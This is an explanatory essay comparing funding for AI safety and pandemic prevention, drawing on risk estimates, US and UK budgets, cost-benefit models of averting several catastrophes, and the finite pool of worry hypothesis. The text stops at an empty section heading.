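Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains why the organisation divides its money among four "worldviews", or sets of assumptions about what matters and how change happens, instead of putting everything into one cause. One worldview favours measurable gains in health and income, another the prevention of global catastrophes, and a third scientific progress, while the fourth gives weight to animals.

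The page also presents the case against this policy. An investor who knew which share would rise most would buy only that share, and a philanthropist has even less reason to diversify, since a failed grant doesn't bankrupt anyone. Coefficient Giving replies that the worldviews differ over values as well as facts, and that there may be no common scale on which to compare a chicken's suffering with a slightly lower chance of human extinction. It also argues that the best opportunities within any worldview run out, so a very large donor who backed only one would end up funding its weaker projects.

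None of this explains why AI gets more than five times as much money as biosecurity, because both belong to the same worldview. Within a worldview, Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns, which means moving money between funds until the next dollar would do as much good in one as in another. The chief executive says in a letter that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions", but wants to spend less attention on them now that nearly every fund is growing.

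Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its growth. An expert in respirators can't easily assess a proposal on machine learning, so the split between AI and pandemics depends partly on how many specialists each team has hired and how many fundable projects they find. The published reasons explain the growth of both budgets better than the ratio between them.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

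The usual method for comparing causes has three criteria. Coefficient Giving's account, as published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, defines importance (or scale) as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness as how little attention others give it, and tractability as whether a funder has clear ways to make progress. An older Open Philanthropy description lists "reduced odds of global catastrophes" among the kinds of good that count towards importance.

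Effective altruists often turn the criteria into three numbers and multiply them:

- the good done by solving 1 per cent of the problem (scale)
- the percentage of the problem solved by increasing resources by 1 per cent (tractability)
- the percentage by which one extra dollar increases resources (neglectedness).

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters because early money usually funds the best ideas and because a dollar is a bigger proportional increase in a small field.

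In an example with invented figures, one risk has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and receives $500 million, while another has a 3 per cent chance and receives $100 million. The two catastrophes would be equally bad, and each doubling of spending removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 3% |
| Present spending | $500 million | $100 million |
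| Increase from another $1 million | 0.2% | 1% |
| Risk removed by that $1 million | 0.0030 percentage points | 0.0045 percentage points |

Under these assumptions, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the risk divided by the spending, so it does about 1.5 times as much good on the smaller risk (3 ÷ 100, compared with 10 ÷ 500). This advantage lasts only until the smaller risk has received about $40 million more, after which a donor should divide the money between the two.

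Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Better use of the next dollar |
|---|---|
| None | Smaller risk, by 1.5 times |
| The smaller risk is 1%, not 3% | Larger risk, by 2 times |
| The smaller risk already receives $200 million | Larger risk, by 1.3 times |
| The smaller catastrophe would be half as bad | Larger risk, by 1.3 times |
| A doubling removes 20% of the larger risk | Larger risk, by 1.4 times |

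Tractability is the weakest input. The two risks would rank equally if doubling the resources spent on the larger one removed about 15 per cent of it instead of 10, and nobody can measure such a difference for AI or for engineered pandemics. The assumption that returns diminish smoothly may also be wrong. A half-built vaccine factory produces no vaccine, and research on controlling AI might achieve little for years until somebody finds a method that works. A field could therefore be too small to succeed, while the calculation wrongly treats the next dollar spent on it as especially valuable.

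### Estimates of the two risks

Most discussions of the scale of these risks start from estimates by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. His estimates cover extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. They are his own judgements, and he asks readers to take them only as rough orders of magnitude.

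The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised their answers. The figures below are medians for the period up to 2100, and the expert figures for each subject come from specialists in it. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

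| Source and outcome | AI | Engineered pathogens | AI risk ÷ pathogen risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 10% | 3.3% | 3 |
| Experts, extinction | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |
| Experts, catastrophe | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 |

For dividing a budget, the last column matters more than the other two. If doubling spending would reduce both risks by the same percentage, the world's money is well divided when it matches the ratio of the risks. Nearly all of it would then go to AI based on the superforecasters' extinction figures, but less than three-quarters based on their catastrophe figures from the same year. They presumably thought a pathogen could kill a billion people but would hardly ever reach everyone. So the choice between preventing extinction and preventing mass death can affect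 the split more than the choice of whose forecasts to use.

The size of the estimates does matter when deciding whether to fund either cause instead of, say, malaria nets. The tournament was less helpful for this decision, because experts and superforecasters stayed far apart even after months of argument. Both groups' estimates are open to doubt, since people who think a risk is high are more likely to become experts on it, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a year or two.

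Coefficient Giving notes that since 2022 AI models have reached benchmarks much sooner than most of either group predicted, but that the experts' forecasts of AI progress were closer. This slightly favours the experts, and is a reason to distrust low estimates of extinction risk that relied on slow progress. It doesn't show that the chance of extinction is 3 per cent, since a system can improve quickly and still remain under control.

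Newer estimates cover different outcomes, so they can't directly replace the old ones. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no date specified. A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute covered a much smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent a year. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problems, but fell back to 0.4 per cent if DNA screening was also compulsory and AI models had stronger safeguards. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, an OpenAI model released in April 2025 had already reached it.

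### Public spending in the United States and Britain

How neglected AI safety and pandemic prevention appear depends on which funders are counted. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave about $1 billion to the agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for health emergencies, and about $980 million to the national stockpile of medicines and equipment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced AI models, received $10 million that year. Together, the two pandemic programmes received about 200 times as much as CAISI.

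FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million again in fiscal 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's total for the year at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, the most the chamber's budget rules allow. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

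More money might not give CAISI more influence. According to Transformer, an outlet funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026 and in June stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

Transformer estimates that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which would put the British institute's budget at roughly £65 million a year. In 2023 the British government said it spent about £1.5 billion a year, over 20 times as much, on biological security, which includes animal and plant disease.

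These ratios exaggerate the difference in how seriously governments take the two risks. Vaccines and warehouses are expensive, while an AI testing institute mostly pays salaries. AI companies also pay for a lot of safety research, but without a government's promise to buy it, hardly anyone would make a vaccine against a disease that may never appear.

They do help explain what philanthropists fund. Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants for 2026 are more than 60 times CAISI's budget, while its biosecurity grants are less than a tenth of what Congress gave the two pandemic programmes in 2024. Private donors can build most of the AI field outside the companies, but in pandemics they can only fill gaps, for example by funding respirators designed for a much deadlier disease than Covid-19.

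The gaps have since widened. In May 2025 the US health department cancelled contracts worth $766 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. In August it wound down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies developed fastest against Covid-19. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026, after WHO had cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Britain decided in 2025 to cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027, and closed the Fleming Fund, which helped poorer countries track drug-resistant infections.

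The money cut from pandemic programmes did not go to AI safety. CAISI's appropriation stayed flat throughout, and the British government cut aid to pay for defence. US officials justified the mRNA cuts by saying that the vaccines protect poorly against upper respiratory infections. The decline in pandemic spending and the emptying of the White House pandemic office both had causes other than AI safety.

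In Britain, concern about AI has even brought biosecurity new money. On 24 October 2026 the government announced around £600 million for AI, largely to defend against threats from it. Biosecurity got the largest share, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and for drugs and vaccines for priority pathogens. The AI Security Institute gets an extra £120 million, which would be £40 million a year if the government spreads it over three years, as it will with the money for a new institute on AI and the economy.

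### The career advice of 80,000 Hours

A growing budget can pay for more work on both AI and pandemics, but a person can only take one full-time job. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do the most good through their work, decided in 2025 to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) justifies the shift by arguing that AGI could plausibly arrive within the next decade, and that people can influence the laws and norms for it more now than later because these aren't yet fixed. It also says 80,000 Hours had too few writers and researchers to cover AI properly alongside everything else. The organization had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the shift changed how it used staff time more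 than what it believed.

How much biosecurity work takes away from AI work at 80,000 Hours depends on the service. Listing a biosecurity vacancy on the job board takes almost nothing away from AI vacancies, but writing an article about biosecurity careers takes days that the writer could have spent on AI. 80,000 Hours therefore kept listing biosecurity jobs, with a higher bar, but stopped most new research outside AI, with an exception for biosecurity where AI increases the danger. It kept its old articles online. It said that the other areas would be "more neglected" and suggested that somebody else start a careers service for biosecurity.

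Readers raised several objections on the Effective Altruism Forum, where 80,000 Hours had first announced the change. In the longest reply, one reader argued that a trusted site built over thirteen years is very hard to replace, and that the new project should have had its own name. The reader also drew the opposite conclusion from the argument about timing, saying that if AGI is five years away, the world needs its biosecurity and nuclear specialists to do their best work now, whatever they think about AI. 80,000 Hours answered that it had to decide how to use the staff and website it already had, and that a site that gave AI no special urgency would misrepresent the organization's views.

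The point about specialists is right, but it is a stronger argument for keeping experienced people where they are than for recruiting new ones. A student who starts a biology degree today may not be useful for a decade. Losing such students is a serious loss to biosecurity only if AGI comes late or never, in which case 80,000 Hours would also have been wrong about AGI timing.

Another reader, untanglerfish, therefore asked 80,000 Hours to commit to returning to a broad focus if AI progress fell short of a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had promised to watch for signs that it was wrong but hadn't named any. Until January 2026, it wrote of AGI "by 2030" on its page. It now writes "within the next decade" and considers 2030 to 2035 more likely than an earlier date. Those dates are still soon enough for its original argument, but without a published benchmark, readers can't tell how much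 later its forecast would have to move before it changed its strategy.

Another criticism was that 80,000 Hours had declared the comparison of causes finished. Arden Koehler, who works there, replied that every organisation has to aim at some intermediate goal in order to do good. She is right, but a careers service that no longer investigates other causes will find it harder to notice when one of them becomes the better choice. By 80,000 Hours' own criteria, an additional adviser in biosecurity becomes more valuable each time one leaves the field.

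### Organisations and staff that cross between fields

Some organisations work on several risks. RAND has a Global and Emerging Risks division that covers AI, biological threats, climate change and rivalry between great powers. Two of its six research centres and initiatives have AI in their names and none has biology, though its researchers also work on biological weapons, as in the strategy with nine measures against AI-assisted attacks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, has separate teams for AI, biosecurity and how governments manage extreme risks. Global Shield campaigns for policies that cover every kind of global catastrophe, including the American law of 2022.

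New donors are also combining the subjects. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for AI, biotechnology and quantum computing together. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, is a much larger source. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, after about $7.6 million in 2024. One of its programmes, "A.I. resilience", covers the safety of models, protection for young users, and preparedness for both natural and AI-enabled biological threats. Unless the foundation publishes separate totals, outsiders won't know how much of that goes to biosecurity.

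Combined programmes may notice dangers that fall between two specialist teams, but they are not fully independent of one another. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors, both appear on RAND's list of supporters. A change of priorities at one funder could therefore affect several organisations at once, which strengthens Cremer and Kemp's complaint about concentrated money. Donors' wealth is also tied to the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth around $130 billion in March 2026, and Tuna and Moskovitz put their Anthropic shares, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

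The evidence on whether staff move between fields is mostly anecdotal. Managers, forecasters and policy specialists seem to move most easily. One person leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on both AI safety and biosecurity, and its chief executive spent most of his time there on global health and was at first sceptical of the AI work. Scientific specialists move mainly to work on problems that involve both fields. For example, SecureBio, which biologists helped to found, now tests whether AI models can assist with dangerous virology.

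Higher pay draws people towards AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Coefficient Giving says that some people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. A virologist who leaves a health department to test models at an AI company may still help prevent a deliberate pandemic, but the department loses someone who could have tracked the next natural pandemic.

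## When a society should not try to avert every catastrophe

The formula that donors use to compare causes assumes that each extra dollar is too small to change how rich society is. That assumption fails for a government that tries to eliminate pandemics, nuclear terrorism and dangerous climate change, because the projects could take several per cent of national income and the disasters could destroy much more. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that the usual test for public projects can give the wrong answer at this scale.

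In cost-benefit analysis, officials estimate a project's costs and benefits in money and approve it if the benefits are larger. They judge each project alone. This works for a dam, because neither the dam nor the flood it prevents changes national income much. But if a country faces five major catastrophes, its best plan may be to avert only three, even if averting each of the five would pass the test. Those three may not be the ones with the highest ratios of benefit to cost.

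### The rule for choosing a set

The rule uses three quantities:

- Willingness to pay, w, is the largest share of its consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to be rid of a catastrophe.
- Cost, t, is the share it would actually have to give up, through a permanent tax.
- Risk aversion, h, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If h is 2, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar a quarter as much as before. Studies in finance and macroeconomics usually put h between 2 and 5.

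The ordinary test approves a project if w is greater than t. Martin and Pindyck first convert both into units of well-being, for any h above 1:

B = (1 − w)^(1 − h) − 1

K = (1 − t)^(1 − h) − 1

Society should then avert whichever set of catastrophes has the highest score:

score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Averting nothing scores 1.

In the model, consumption grows steadily until a catastrophe strikes at random and permanently removes part of it. The benefits of averting catastrophes add because each type of catastrophe is a separate term in the sum that gives expected well-being, and averting it removes that term without changing the others. The costs multiply because each tax applies to the consumption left after the other taxes, so two taxes of 10 per cent leave 81 per cent of consumption (0.9 × 0.9).

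As society averts more catastrophes, each new benefit is a smaller proportion of a growing total, while each new tax still takes its full share. This is because a loss hurts poor people more than rich ones. Protection against one catastrophe is especially valuable while another still threatens to make everyone poor. Once that other threat is gone, the remaining catastrophe would strike a richer society, which could bear the loss more easily. If h were exactly 1, the benefits would multiply too, and the ordinary test would work for any number of projects.

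### Two invented hazards

Suppose h is 2. Averting hazard A would cost 10 per cent of society's consumption, and society would sacrifice up to 50 per cent to avert it. Averting hazard B would cost 7 per cent, and society would sacrifice up to 10 per cent. Both projects pass the ordinary test because each costs less than society would sacrifice for it.

For hazard A, the benefit is 1 (1 ÷ 0.5 − 1) and the cost is 0.111 (1 ÷ 0.9 − 1). For hazard B, the benefit is 0.111 and the cost is 0.075.

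| Averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | | 1.00 |
| Hazard B alone | 1.111 ÷ 1.075 | 1.03 |
| Hazard A alone | 2 ÷ 1.111 | 1.80 |
| Both | 2.111 ÷ (1.111 × 1.075) | 1.77 |

Averting both is much better than averting neither, but slightly worse than averting A alone. When h is 2, the score means that averting A alone is as good as leaving both hazards in place and making everyone 80 per cent richer.

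Once society has averted hazard A, it would pay at most 5.3 per cent of its consumption to avert hazard B, so a price of 7 per cent is too high. If the price falls far enough, averting both becomes the best choice.

| Cost of averting hazard B | Score for A alone | Score for both |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| 6% | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| 5% | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| 4% | 1.80 | 1.82 |

In general, a second project is worth adding if its benefit divided by its cost, both measured in well-being, is greater than 1 plus the benefit of the first. Here the threshold is 2, and the ratio for averting hazard B is only 1.48 when doing so costs 7 per cent. Averting B fails this test because averting A has already made the future safer. The cost of averting A doesn't appear in the condition, so averting B would fail even if averting A were free.

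Few real projects eliminate a risk completely. In the model, a project that removes 40 per cent of a risk has 40 per cent of the benefit of eliminating it. If the project against hazard A removed only 40 per cent of the risk, the hurdle would fall to 1.4 and the project against hazard B would clear it.

Choosing the best project first and then the next best doesn't always work either. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes, again with h at 2. The first has a w of one half and a cost of one third, and the other two each have a w of three eighths and a cost of one fifth. The first is the best single choice, with a score of 1.33. Adding one of the others raises the score to 1.39, and adding the last lowers it to 1.37. Averting only the second and third gives the highest score, 1.41, but a government that began with the first would never reach that combination. With many hazards,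 a government has to compare every possible set.

Small hazards can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. If each has a w of 2 per cent and costs 1.5 per cent to avert, society should avert only 17 of them when h is 2, and only six when h is 4.

### Seven real hazards

Martin and Pindyck tried the rule on seven catastrophes, using what they call rough numbers. They expressed deaths as an equivalent loss of consumption.

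| Catastrophe | Expected number per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Avert if h = 2? | Avert if h = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17.5% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | No | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | Yes | No |
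| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | No | No |

Preventing a major pandemic is a good investment at both values of h. Climate and bioterrorism swap ranks because a high h gives more weight to rare, severe losses than to frequent, mild ones.

Martin and Pindyck guessed the cost of averting a pandemic because they knew of no estimate for early detection and fast vaccine production. They also assumed that a bioterrorist attack would kill few people and do most of its damage through panic and lost trade. Anyone who fears an engineered pandemic would assume a much larger loss. Their list of catastrophes does not include AI.

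All seven projects pass the ordinary test at both values of h, so a government that relied on it would mistakenly avert all seven. By the formula, with h at 2, averting all seven is as good as a permanent rise in consumption of about 27 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the best five. With h at 4, the figures are 48 and 51 per cent. So on Martin and Pindyck's numbers, a government using the ordinary test would still get about 95 per cent of the possible gain.

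### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones considers a single risk and begins with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so Jones suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

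He acknowledges that the comparison is limited because the pandemic was short and nobody showed that 4 per cent was the right amount. The two cases also differ because people who stayed at home in 2020 knew that this would slow the virus, whereas it is much less clear how far a given amount of money would reduce the danger from AI.

His main argument starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies count as the value of preventing one death when they decide on safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, spending 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

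The model's main case assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone at the end of ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. This case gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

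| Change to the main case | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the uncertain assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

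The main result is inconsistent with the paper's own assumptions. The model treats yearly consumption of about $56,000 as a person's income, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years costs about $88,000. This spending lowers that person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The probable cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods. This makes life look ten times too valuable relative to the cost.

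If so, the main case's 15.8 per cent of GDP a year is the right amount to spend on a risk of 10 per cent. A risk of 5 per cent would justify about 8 per cent, and a risk of 1 per cent would justify nothing unless the spending were more effective than Jones assumes. The simulations would have the same problem.

The simpler argument still holds. One per cent of income for ten years costs the average person about $5,600, which is a fair price for lowering the risk of death by 0.056 percentage points. It is unclear whether AI safety spending could lower the risk that much, and knowing the value of life doesn't answer that question. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

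### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the standard methods of US agencies. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Relying mainly on Toby Ord's estimates, they calculate about a 1.85 per cent chance of such a catastrophe over the next decade. That gives the average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

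They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and judge that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then takes four steps:

1. A catastrophe that killed five billion of the world's nine billion people would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying.
2. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average.
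3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.

About 80 per cent of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even without counting future generations or foreigners. Under Shulman and Thornley's preferred assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

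Shulman and Thornley make this argument partly for political reasons. Many advocates of preventing extinction appeal to the huge number of people who might live in the future. Voters would not accept that reasoning, because it could justify almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley therefore want advocates to ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports. They would add measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, if citizens were willing to pay for them. A contribution of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

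The weakest number is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment clarifies the claim but adds no evidence for it. Jones makes far less favourable assumptions. In his main case, spending $400 billion to reduce AI risk would lower it by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from their package.

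The package also contains very little AI policy. Of the $320 billion itemised, about $300 billion is for biological threats, $10 billion for nuclear war and $10 billion for AI. The package as a whole could therefore have a favourable result even if one part had a poor result on its own.

The biological measures have separate support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. This is the strongest part of the argument because it relies on a past event and does not require an estimate of extinction risk.

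### Deaths and lost consumption

Martin and Pindyck's rule is about lost consumption, but the worst pandemics and AI disasters would mainly kill people. To include deaths, Martin and Pindyck treat the loss of 1 per cent of the population as equal to a 5 per cent fall in everyone's consumption, which is why a virus that killed 3.5 per cent of people appears in their table as a loss of 17.5 per cent. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that the multiple is so high because people who die lose everything, while a fall in consumption spreads a small loss across everyone.

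A later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019), estimated that society should be willing to give up 10 per cent or more of its annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. It also found that the risk of pandemics makes people willing to pay more for protection against economic disasters, and vice versa. This is the same effect that makes averting hazard B worth more while hazard A remains.

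Converting deaths into lost consumption stops making sense for the largest disasters. If the death of 1% of the population counts as a 5% loss of consumption, an event that killed a fifth of humanity would count as the loss of all consumption. The model also assumes that society survives each catastrophe and may suffer it again, which is impossible with extinction.

Extinction risks can reverse the rule. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 per cent, and removing the second raises it from 50 to 100 per cent. The second project is worth twice as much once the first has succeeded, because people are more likely to be alive to benefit. With two risks of 1 per cent each, the effect almost disappears. So the case for leaving some catastrophes alone applies to disasters that make survivors poorer.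 It is not a reason to neglect one extinction risk because a government is already working on another.

### Measures that affect several risks

Some measures lower more than one risk. Martin and Pindyck's framework can handle this by treating risks that share a remedy as a single catastrophe, but their table lists the full cost of averting each hazard separately. It includes the cost of rapid vaccine production under both mega-viruses and bioterrorism, and the cost of surveillance under both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism.

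When h is 4, averting bioterrorism is not worthwhile at a cost of 3 per cent, but it would be worth adding to the other four if it cost less than about 1.9 per cent. A government that has already paid for vaccine factories and disease surveillance might well get the extra protection for less than that. The same reasoning favours DNA screening.

One preventive measure can also reduce the benefit of another. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first probability, and a network that monitors waste water would halve the second. Whichever measure is introduced first would remove half a percentage point of risk, and the other would then remove only a quarter of a point.

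One preventive measure can reduce the benefit of another. This overlap doesn't depend on how rich a society is, so it matters even for small budgets. It is greater within a field than between fields. For example, wastewater monitoring leaves less for other pandemic measures to achieve, but doesn't change the risk of losing control of an AI system.

### Unknown probabilities for AI

To apply the rule to AI, a government would need to know how often an AI catastrophe is likely to happen, how much damage it would do, and how much prevention would cost. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these. Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three risks they cover. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), most cost-benefit studies of global catastrophe consider only one risk, and most rely on heavy assumptions, simulations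 or expert opinion.

Martin and Pindyck give an example of two catastrophes that would each halve consumption on a known future date. Society would give up 40 per cent of its consumption to avert one if the other were still coming, but only 33 per cent if the other did not exist. In their model, a government that expects AI to do serious economic damage, and doubts it can prevent this, therefore has more reason to prevent pandemics.

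Officials can still start from a measure's cost and work out how much it would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile, as they could for the UK's risk register. At Shulman and Thornley's lowest values, their $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Even someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 1 in 1,000 should approve the spending if it removed about 1/65 of that risk. Spending at Jones's scale would need much stronger evidence under the same method, because the money could otherwise pay for hospitals or schools.

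The method does not help when a measure might increase the danger. Shulman and Thornley admit that experts disagree about the likely effects of some of their nuclear proposals, and the same could be true of untried AI policies.

### Whether present budgets are large enough to matter

The $400 billion package would cost about 0.14 per cent of US GDP a year. Suppose it were permanent and its benefits were 20 times its cost, so that society would give up 2.9 per cent of its consumption to have it. The next project would then have to return more than $1.03 for every dollar spent if h is 2, or $1.09 if h is 4, instead of just over $1. This increase is far smaller than the differences between estimates of the benefits.

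Actual spending on AI safety is much smaller still. Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants for 2026 are about 0.004 per cent of US GDP. The rule would become important if governments spent several per cent of GDP on each catastrophe, or found a cheap way to remove one very large risk. Under the rule, paying for AI safety is not currently a reason for governments to reject a good pandemic measure.

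A department with a fixed budget still has to choose between the two projects. But the finance ministry sets that budget, and could raise it if both projects are worth more than they cost.

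## Whether worry about one threat reduces worry about another

According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so when they become more worried about one threat they become less worried about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why public concern about the environment rises and falls. If the hypothesis is right, a campaign that made people more worried about AI would reduce public support for pandemic prevention.

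The hypothesis can refer to private concern, attention or the political agenda, which have different limits. Private concern is how serious a person thinks a threat is, and someone can rate both pandemics and AI at 9 out of 10. Attention, such as news coverage and online posts, is scarcer because a new front-page story usually replaces an old one. Space on the political agenda is also scarce because a legislature has limited time for debates and votes.

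### Concern about climate change during Covid-19

Covid-19 provided a natural test because it was a frightening new threat that arrived when most people already had an opinion about climate change. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into the country's lockdown.

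The average answer hardly changed on three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change. The average for the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and man-made. When they had to name the bigger threat to the UK's future, 43 per cent chose Covid-19 and 42 per cent climate change. For the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent Covid-19.

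This study is stronger than most because it followed the same people, but a third of the original sample dropped out before the second survey. The questions also measured beliefs about climate change more than feelings of anxiety. Large climate protests and the Australian wildfires happened between the two surveys and could have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. AI is a newer subject, so opinions about it may be easier to change.

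A US survey gives the hypothesis more support. For *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) surveyed 3,203 adults in April 2020, randomly assigning each a short questionnaire about either the coronavirus or climate change. (The lead author is the risk researcher Ann Bostrom, not the philosopher Nick Bostrom.) Eight hundred of them also chose which of six kinds of research they wanted the government to fund, three on pandemics and three on climate.

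| Average number of research areas supported | Coronavirus questionnaire | Climate questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic research (out of three) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Climate research (out of three) | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Total (out of six) | 2.33 | 2.45 |

People supported more research on whichever threat they had just been thinking about. Total support hardly changed, as we would expect if people had a fixed amount of concern. But everyone had answered questions about one threat or the other before choosing, so we can't tell whether thinking about the virus lowered support for climate research or thinking about climate change raised it.

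Bostrom and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they compared individuals. People who supported more pandemic research also tended to support more climate research, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for political views. They call this "crowding-in" and suggest that some people see both threats as shared problems that need a strong government response. Part of the correlation may come from people who tick many boxes whatever the subject. The two findings are compatible because someone who cares about both threats can still be influenced by the one a survey has just mentioned.

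### The fall in attention

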